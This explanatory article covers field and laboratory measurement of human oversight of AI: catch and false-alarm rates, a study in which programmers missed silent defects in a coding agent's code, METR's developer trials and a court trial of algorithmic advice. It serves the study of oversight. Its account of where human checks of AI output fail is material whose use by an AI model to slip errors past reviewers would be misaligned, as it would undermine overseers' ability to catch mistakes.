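# Field trials and in-deployment measurement of human oversight of AI

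## What human oversight of AI is and why laboratory measurements may mislead

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces or does, and have the power to correct or stop it. Examples include a radiologist reviewing the regions that software has marked on a scan, and a programmer reading the code written by an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Hospitals, public agencies and software companies rely on such checks because AI systems still make mistakes and because somebody has to answer for the result. Most measurements of how well these checks work come from laboratories, where researchers choose the tasks, the errors and the participants. A smaller body of work measures oversight in people's real jobs.

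Human oversight of AI has long lacked an agreed definition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition developed by computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers during a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate human activity with the goal of "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system does a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. This criterion matters most for measurement, because a hospital can appoint a reviewer who clicks through every case without making harm any less likely.

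The same definition allows for three grades of effectiveness. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control once the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, because the person has to notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, where the person rejects wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that the two together do better than either alone. The seminar's report, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, adds four conditions that an overseer has to meet: epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the situation), causal power (being able to change the outcome), self-control, and fitting intentions (roughly, wanting to do the job properly).

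Lawmakers already rely on human oversight working. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems, override their outputs and stop them, while staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. This duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Legislators postponed these dates in 2026, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026). The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

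### The four outcomes of a check

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's task as signal detection, a framework from psychology for tasks in which people must pick out a signal from noise. The signal is an AI error. The AI's output is either right or wrong, and the human either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

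| | Human accepts | Human rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| AI is wrong | Miss | Catch |

Two rates follow from the table. The catch rate is the number of catches divided by the number of wrong outputs. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of right outputs. Neither is much use alone, because an overseer who rejects everything has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

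Many organisations can easily measure the acceptance rate, which is the share of all outputs that the human approves. Suppose that an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and that two overseers each reject 50, so both have an acceptance rate of 95%. The first rejects exactly the 50 wrong outputs. The second rejects 50 at random, and so on average catches 2.5 errors and throws out 47.5 good outputs.

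| | Rejects the 50 wrong outputs | Rejects 50 at random (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 50 | 2.5 |
| Errors missed | 0 | 47.5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 47.5 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 5% |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

The acceptance rates are identical, though one overseer removes every error and the other does slightly worse than nothing, since the rejections mostly hit good work. A third overseer could reject 50 right outputs, let all 50 errors through, and still show 95%. The reason is simple algebra. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

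acceptance rate = 1 − [*e* × *C* + (1 − *e*) × *F*].

That is one equation with two unknowns, or three if the AI's error rate is also unknown, as it usually is. To solve it, somebody has to establish the ground truth, the correct answer for each case, for a sample of both accepted and rejected outputs. Misses are among the accepted outputs, which people seldom look at again.

An overseer who rejects outputs at random has equal catch and false-alarm rates, however many outputs they reject. A gap between the two rates is therefore the sign that an overseer can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Averages across both rows of the four-outcome table can hide the lack of such a gap. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), for example, compared people's accuracy with and without AI help on 122 test items on which an AI model had low confidence. On the 46 items that the model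 had answered correctly, one form of help raised human accuracy well above the unaided level. On the 76 that it had got wrong, where the researchers needed human judgment most, the same help brought no meaningful gain, and people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answer more often than not.

### What a laboratory study can show

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) is a good example of what laboratory studies are for. Its 36 participants, who had at least basic knowledge of Python, were asked to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, had a blatant defect on another and had a silent defect on the third. The blatant defect made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment that pointed to the problem. Code with the silent defect broke a requirement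 or failed in an unusual case, but passed the checks. Participants had to get a pass before they could hand in their work, and were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight that people often conflate. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough participants said they were. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did, such as inspecting code, running extra tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect.

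Across 71 tasks with a silent defect, the programmers fixed 28 of the defects (39%). They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks (92%), and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 misses (79%). A manager who relied on the number of extra checks or on the programmers' confidence would therefore have overestimated how many defects they caught.

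Because the researchers knew where each defect lay, they could also trace where oversight failed. In 23 tasks the extra checking stayed generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks participants examined a risk that followed from the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and repaired it in 26. (The other two repairs came by a different route.) In one task, the agent had to turn a member's charges into a running total, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. The supplied example would not reveal it, and nor would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge.

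Some of the findings suggest that activity logs can be a misleading measure of oversight. Participants were not typing for about 62% of the time they spent on silent defects they fixed, compared with about 43% for those they missed. Pauses may reflect reading and thinking, so counting keystrokes could rank overseers in the wrong order. Other work has also found a gap between confidence and accuracy. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

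The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers wrote, as the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It therefore should not be read as the share of an agent's errors that working programmers catch.

### Why the figures may not carry over

Laboratory conditions differ from working conditions in several ways, and these differences do not all bias the results in the same direction, so no simple correction is possible.

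In a laboratory study, the experimenter sets the error rate. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, four of the six tasks began with a defect. Few organisations would keep using a system that failed so often, and people behave differently when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments that varied the share of targets among the items people labelled. When targets were more common, people missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. In one experiment, individuals missed over half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. Labelling is not the same job as overseeing an AI, but if the pattern holds for oversight, a study in which the AI errs often will overstate the share of errors that people catch at work.

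The error rate also changes how often an overseer's rejections are correct, even if the overseer's skill stays the same. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs. If 500 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, the overseer makes 400 correct rejections and 50 wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten rejections are right. If only 50 contain errors, the overseer makes 40 correct rejections and 95 wrong ones, so about three in ten are right. An overseer whose rejections are usually wrong might well start to object less.

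Laboratory tasks can also differ from the work people oversee in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes the empirical research on oversight as largely controlled studies of "mostly artificial verification tasks using proxy measures". Its interviews with 17 experienced developers found a lot of oversight that happens before there is anything to verify, when developers configure an agent or plan with it. An experiment that gives people a finished output leaves this out. It also gives them a written brief for somebody else's problem, whereas people at work often know what the output is for and what would count as a disaster.

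Participants may have less expertise than real overseers. Only seven of the 36 people in the coding study rated themselves advanced programmers. They fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 17% for the six beginners. The groups are small, but judging by expertise alone, the overall figure probably understates what a team of senior engineers would catch.

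Missing an error in a laboratory has little consequence. One participant in the coding study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and so did not seem worth more effort. An experimenter can give people what the seminar calls epistemic access and causal power, but it is harder to give them fitting intentions. Real stakes do not necessarily improve oversight, however. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Few experiments include workplace pressures such as a queue of waiting patients or a manager who wants the backlog cleared.

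Sessions are also short. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. The format is reasonable for learning what people need from an interface, which was their aim, but it cannot show how an overseer's attention changes after months of mostly correct outputs. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring. People also check less when a system seems to work well. In interviews that preceded the coding experiment, one regular user of AI described checking the system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. Long use could also help by teaching people where a system tends to fail.

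Finally, participants know that someone is watching. In the coding study, they wore gaze-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded bodily signals, while the researchers captured their screens. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had done. One concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may account for part of the rise, but someone who suspects a trap is in a different state of mind from someone approving the fortieth routine output of the day.

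### Measuring oversight in real work

Researchers have several ways to study oversight where it takes place. In a randomized field trial, they randomly assign which of the professionals' real tasks, cases or patients get AI help, as in one trial that used software developers' own to-do lists. In a silent trial, an AI runs on live cases but staff do not see its outputs. Telemetry, the data a product records automatically, includes counts of what users approve, edit and override. Field researchers observe or interview people who oversee AI to find out what they check and why. An organisation can plant known errors in a person's work and count how many the person stops. In a natural experiment, researchers use an event they did not arrange, such as a software fault or a rule change, that alters the AI's role in some cases but not others.

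Several of these designs compare people or cases with the AI to a control group, which lacks the AI but is otherwise similar. The two groups can be hard to make alike. If doctors choose when to consult an AI, they may do so mainly for hard cases, and the AI will then appear to make results worse. Randomization avoids this problem, called a selection effect, by assigning cases to the groups by chance. On average, the groups will then have similar proportions of hard and easy cases and be similar in everything else that might matter, including things nobody recorded.

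The unit of randomization is what the coin toss assigns to a condition. If it is a single case, the same doctor works sometimes with the AI and sometimes without it. This comparison is efficient, but carry-over can blur it, because what the doctor learns from the AI influences later decisions made without it. Assigning each doctor to one condition largely prevents this but requires many more doctors.

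Even a well-randomized trial would give a slightly different answer each time it was run, because chance affects who and what ends up in it. A confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. For the 28 silent defects fixed out of 71, a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 51%. This calculation treats the 71 tasks as independent, but they came from 36 people, so the proper interval may be wider. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance, not for problems such as unrealistic tasks. When researchers compare a group that has AI with a control group, they calculate the interval for the difference between the groups. If it includes zero, the data are compatible with the AI having made no difference, though a wide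 interval is also compatible with a large difference.

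## Randomized trials on developers' own tasks

Software development is convenient for field trials because programmers check AI output as part of their daily work, and their tools keep a dated record of almost everything they produce. The best-known trial comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems. METR ran it to find out whether AI makes experienced developers faster, not to measure human oversight. But a developer's time on a task includes reading, testing and repairing what the AI wrote, so the trial gives some idea of how much time oversight takes. Its results can also be used to compare how fast developers think they work with AI to their actual speed.

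### How the 2025 trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience on their project, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

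Each developer first listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split large ones so that most would take two hours or less. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After these forecasts, a simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI on each task.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They did the tasks in any order they liked and usually recorded their screens. They submitted their finished code for each task as a pull request, a proposed change that another developer typically reviews before it becomes part of the project. They then reported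 the time they had actively spent on the task before and after that review.

The main strength of METR's design is that the researchers had the list of jobs before randomization, so they could hold each job fixed and measure the time it took. In studies that count finished tasks or lines of code, AI can raise the count without anybody getting more done, for example by writing wordier code or by making it easy to split one job into two.

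The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. A plain comparison of averages has the AI tasks taking 34% longer. By chance, however, the coin had given AI to slightly harder tasks: developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *A* + *δ* × log *F* + *ε*,

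where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient *β* then compares tasks that developers had expected to be equally long. Because the equation works in logarithms, the percentage change in time is e^*β* − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

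### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, having used the tools for weeks, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. Their forecasts were less accurate than the developers', with average expected reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

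The developers overestimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI. Suppose a task took 119 minutes with AI. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time must also think the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand, which is about 50% higher than the trial's estimate of 100. Developers had to imagine this figure because they could only observe how long the task actually took.

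Although the developers' forecasts were wrong about the overall level, they correlated fairly well with the actual times for individual tasks (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). The developers also had some sense of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings.

This error helps explain how a slowdown could happen. Developers in the AI condition did not have to use AI, so if they had judged the tool correctly, they would have dropped it whenever it slowed them down, and at worst the two conditions should have taken about the same time. Overconfidence would lead them to keep using it when it did not save time. Developers may also have given up some speed for comfort. A few said that working with AI felt like less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

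Self-reported gains have since become much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026 for *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median reported gains in the value of their work were smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. For March 2025, when METR's trial was under way, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times.

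AI tools improved a great deal in that year, so some of the growth is surely real, but it is hard to say how much. METR's staff, who know the trial best, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

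Evaluations of human oversight should measure how well people work with an AI, because asking them is a poor substitute. In the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers were confident in most of the cases where they missed a defect. The developers in METR's trial similarly misjudged their own speed, even though they were working on code they had known for years.

### What the trial recorded about checking

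METR's paper contains some of the better field data on how experts treat AI output. Becker and colleagues had usage records for the 13 developers they had given Cursor subscriptions. These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. When they rejected one, they either tried a different prompt or gave up and undid the changes. One developer reported losing at least an hour this way before solving the problem by hand.

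In the exit survey, 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code that they used. All the developers said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often made major changes. The researchers also hired people to label what the developers were doing in screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. In 44 AI-allowed tasks with usable recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. The labellers labelled shorter recordings first, so these shares may not hold for longer tasks.

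On a 119-minute task, 9% is about 11 minutes. That is a noticeable amount of time, though it probably leaves out some oversight work, such as running tests on code that the developer then threw away. Those 11 minutes cannot explain the slowdown on their own, because AI saved developers some time on writing code and looking things up.

The 44% acceptance rate does not measure how well this checking worked, because developers may reject code that is wrong, code that breaks the project's style, or code they would rather write their own way. Nobody established which of the rejected outputs were faulty, so the trial has no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

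The closest thing to a quality measure is the time developers spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed their code. This averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 minutes without, a difference that could be due to chance. The result suggests that developers did not use AI to push careless work onto their reviewers, but this measure covers only the problems that a reviewer noticed. To find out what both author and reviewer missed, the researchers would have had to count the defects in the code months later.

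### Why AI slowed the developers down, and whether it really did

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found some evidence for five and some evidence against six, and could not decide about the other ten. The five were the developers' overconfidence in the tool, their close familiarity with their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's frequent unreliability, and its lack of the developers' unwritten knowledge. One developer explained that the AI lacked the information that a particular line of code had to be kept because it handled an unusual case of compatibility with older versions. The researchers warn against relying on any single cause, because the trial was too small to test each one properly.

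The projects were unusual, since most programmers do not maintain a ten-year-old codebase with strict rules for contributions. Becker and colleagues largely acknowledge this, and say that their result is compatible with large time savings on new projects or in unfamiliar code. Developers in the study lost more time on kinds of task that they already knew well, which is consistent with that view. The unusual setting is, if anything, more interesting for oversight, because these developers were about as well equipped to judge an AI's work as anyone could be. The same knowledge also made them fast without AI. An overseer who knows less may gain more time from AI but be less able to see what is wrong with its output.

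The sample was also small, at 16 developers, and METR did not pick them at random. It started with 51 people who had filled in an interest form and narrowed them down to about 20 with a strong record on their projects, some of whom later dropped out. Each developer worked under both conditions, so the 246 tasks matter more than the number of developers in judging whether AI slowed this group down. About three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but the interval for the slowdown starts at only +2%. The researchers got similar intervals when they allowed for similarities among each person's tasks, but a method that treats both the developers and their tasks as samples gave a somewhat wider one. The trial therefore provides moderate evidence that AI slowed this group down, weak evidence of how much, and very little evidence about developers in general.

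There is little clear evidence that inexperience with Cursor explains the result. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models in some form, but those with Cursor experience did not clearly do better than the rest. Developers also did not obviously improve over their first 50 hours of use, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks hardly changed the result.

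The trial had too few developers with more than 50 hours of practice to show whether long practice makes a difference. The paper's analysis included only one, who was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had more than 100 hours. This person was slower with AI, and counting them brought the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero.

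Other objections concern the way METR ran the experiment, and here the researchers could usually check.

- Developers reported their own times. Where screen recordings allowed a comparison, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the self-reports 24%.
- Some developers may have broken the rules. Labellers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. METR had already removed one participant, whose first tasks showed widespread cheating.
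- Developers left 13 assigned tasks unfinished, seven without AI and six with it. Among those who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%.
- AI may have tempted people to do more than the task required. Those who said that this had happened to them were in fact slowed down less than the others.

The researchers could not rule out that taking part changed how developers behaved. All of them knew which condition they were in, and several said the study had sometimes led them to use AI more than was sensible. Hourly pay also gave them no reason to hurry, with or without AI. METR avoided bonuses for finished tasks because these might have encouraged developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

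The most important limit is that most of the work took place in February and March 2025, and developers in late 2026 have far stronger tools. The paper also mentions a participant who said after the study that they would probably not join another one, because they did not want to give up AI for half their work. That reluctance turned out to matter more for the method than any of the objections above.

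### How the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with the same basic design. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original study, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider mix of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

In February 2026, METR published the estimates in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that they were unreliable. With AI, tasks took the ten returning developers an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both groups were probably faster with AI, although both intervals include zero.

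The estimate for the original group went from 19% slower to 18% faster. The sign is easy to misread because METR calls the later result "a speedup of -18%". The review *Vibe Coding* (2026), for example, describes the estimate as essentially unchanged from the year before. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first covers 16 people and the second only the ten who agreed to come back.

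METR issued its warning partly because developers had become attached to AI agents and more of them refused to join a study that would take AI away for half of their tasks. One developer from the original group wrote, "I'm torn", because they wanted to help with new data but liked AI too much. The lower pay probably led to more refusals. These refusals left the trial without the developers who expected the most from AI.

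In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who joined the trial said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

### How withheld tasks change the answer

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six of them take 110 minutes because of the extra checking, and the other four take 30 minutes.

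| | All ten tasks submitted | Three of the best AI tasks withheld | All four withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time without AI | 1,000 min | 700 min | 600 min |
| Total time with AI | 780 min | 690 min | 660 min |
| Apparent effect of AI | 22% less time | 1% less time | 10% more time |

The AI and the developer are the same in every column, but withholding three tasks makes a large benefit almost disappear, and withholding a fourth turns it into a slowdown. (METR's equation averages percentage changes instead of adding up minutes, so it would give different figures, but they would move in the same direction.) Randomization can't correct for the withheld tasks, because it happens after the developer has chosen what to submit. The 10% slowdown in the last column is correct for the six submitted tasks but wrong for the developer's work as a whole.

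Unfinished tasks can also bias the results. Some developers in the follow-up were less likely to complete a task after it was randomly assigned to the no-AI group, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers mainly abandon tasks that turn out to be hard, the remaining no-AI tasks are easier and their average completion time falls. This makes AI look worse than it is, even on the tasks that developers did submit to the study. Adjusting for forecasts of how long tasks would take, as METR did in 2025, can reduce this bias when the abandoned tasks were expected to be long, but not when they proved harder than expected.

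Agents also made it difficult to measure how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task took 25 minutes of the developer's attention and 65 minutes of elapsed time. A careful developer running one agent could still record this accurately, but METR considered the reported times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once and switched between them.

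METR concluded that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up these developers, though it thought the bias was limited because the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks. The estimates could also err in the other direction, since people who get used to working with agents may become slower without them, and this carry-over would make AI look better by comparison. Some participants also said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions. If people check less when they use AI, some of the time they save comes from skipping oversight. METR does not report which condition had the better code.

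### Experiments that do not take AI away

METR has considered running short, intensive experiments with higher pay, so that fewer developers refuse or drop out. It has also considered assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole study, which would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks to avoid having them randomized. But developers who dislike losing AI for half their tasks would dislike losing it for all of them even more, and the trial would need many more participants.

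METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. It randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached after eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

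Programmers have much less reason to refuse a trial that compares two models, and they cannot withhold tasks when the task is fixed. But the work is no longer their own, so the pilot has some of the weaknesses of a laboratory study. It also does not measure how either model compares with no AI, and researchers may no longer be able to test that with programmers in any realistic way.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR tried to judge the effect of AI inside the company, using extensive access to internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions.

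### Trials that count output

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured developers' output. It combined three field experiments, with 4,867 developers in total, that randomly assigned access to an AI coding assistant. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, as measured by pull requests. The sample is far larger than METR's, and these developers were also doing their normal jobs. But the assistant was an early one that used a model weaker than GPT-4, and pull requests vary in how much work they involve.

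In a trial at Google by Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), which is sometimes grouped with that study, developers with AI were 21% faster, but on a task the researchers had written for the trial. Becker and colleagues therefore class it with experiments on artificial tasks. In the best known of these, developers with AI built a very basic web server 56% faster, but AI models have probably seen that sort of exercise many times in training.

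Microsoft's study of its own engineers is larger and more recent, but not randomized. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers from January to April 2026, after the company began offering Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that developers operate by typing commands. They estimate that engineers who took up the tools merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The increase lasted through the four months, which is evidence against it being only a novelty effect.

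The weak point is the estimate of what engineers would have produced without the tools, because they chose for themselves whether to use them, which created a selection effect. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. The odds were more than three times as high for engineers when more than a quarter of their colleagues under the same senior manager used it as when none did. A busy engineer on an enthusiastic team might have increased their output anyway. The 24% also does not measure the effect of having AI compared with having none, since Microsoft's engineers already had other versions of Copilot.

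Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found that the effect of AI agents can depend greatly on whether developers already use AI tools. They compared open-source projects that had started to accept code from agents with similar projects that had not. Where agents were the first AI tool to leave visible traces, the number of commits (saved changes to the code) rose by 36%. Where developers had already been using AI code editors, the increase was only 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

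### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who or what got AI | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Tasks, by chance | Time per task | 19% more time |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | Tasks, by chance | Time per task | 18% less time |
| METR follow-up, new developers | Tasks, by chance | Time per task | 4% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Developers, by chance | Pull requests | 26% more |
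| Paradis and colleagues | Developers, by chance | Time on a set task | 21% faster |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Engineers, by their own choice | Merged pull requests | About 24% more |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Projects, by their own choice | Commits | 36% or 3% more |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because a percentage change in time per task produces a different percentage change in output. A developer who takes 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22), and one who takes 19% longer finishes about 16% fewer. The studies also span several years, during which the tools went from completing lines of code to carrying out whole tasks.

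What a trial measures depends on whether it randomizes tasks or people. If it randomizes tasks from a list, it measures what AI does to the work on that list. If it randomizes people, the result also includes work they would never have started without AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes between gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value, and notes that the three can differ widely. For example, a researcher might use an AI agent to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week by hand. The gain on that task is enormous, and a count of output also rises. But if nobody had built the dashboard before because it wasn't worth a week of work, the gain in value is small.

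Neither kind of trial accounts well for effects on other people. A colleague usually reviews a developer's pull request, but METR's participants recorded only their own time, so the 19% excludes the hours reviewers spent on their code. In a trial that assigns individuals, some of those reviewers will be in the control group. If AI-written code takes longer to review, these reviewers get less of their own work done, which makes the AI group look better by comparison.

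This burden appears to be substantial. In the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied, code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 35% where agents were the first AI tool and by 43% where they were not. The second group's code thus became harder to check, while the amount produced hardly grew. *Vibe Coding* cites figures from Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering data, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. These figures are observational, and teams that use a lot of AI may differ from others in many ways. To test them, a trial would have to randomly assign AI to whole teams, record the reviewers' hours as well as the developers', and keep counting defects after the code was in use.

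## Randomized trials of algorithmic advice in courts and child protection

In the coding trials, the developers who checked the AI's work were also the people whose time the researchers measured. In courts and child protection agencies, an official receives an algorithm's advice, but the decision affects a defendant or a child. A trial therefore has to establish both whether the advice changes the official's decisions and whether the changed decisions are better for the people concerned. Researchers randomly assign whether the official sees the advice, and the official makes the final decision either way.

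### The pretrial trial in Dane County

When police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, an official soon holds a short hearing to set the terms of that person's release until the case is resolved. The county calls this official a commissioner, but most of the research papers use the word "judge". The main choice is between a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before release.

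The algorithm in the trial, the Public Safety Assessment, uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6 each, and it flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The technology is simple by current standards. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and to be rounded to make scoring easy.

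*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that randomized cases by case number. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the last digit was even. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

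The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from its first year, including only each person's first hearing. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Without advice (943 cases) | With advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail over $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
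| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The two columns have nearly the same totals, but the judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations more often with the advice (75.5% of cases) than without it (69.9%). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, calculated these rates by comparing each decision with the recommendation, including in cases where the judge had not seen it. In both groups, the judge was more lenient than the algorithm in about 70% of the mismatches.

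This judge made the recommended decision in 75.5% of cases when shown the recommendation and in about 70% when not shown it, so the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The acceptance rate alone overstates the advice's influence, so measuring the effect required the comparison cases without a recommendation.

### Safe, preventable and risky defendants

Judging whether the advice improved decisions would require knowing how each defendant would behave under each possible decision. Imai and colleagues simplify the decision to a choice between detention and release, and divide defendants into three groups.

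| Group | If detained | If released |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | No new crime | New crime |
| Risky | New crime | New crime |

The researchers assume that nobody would commit a crime only if detained, which rules out a fourth group. Helpful advice would lead the judge to release more of the safe defendants and detain more of the preventable ones. Whether the judge should detain risky defendants depends on how great a burden it is to hold them.

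The court's records only partly reveal which group a person belongs to.

| What the records show | Possible group |
|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | Safe |
| Released, new crime | Preventable or risky |
| Detained, no new crime | Safe or preventable |
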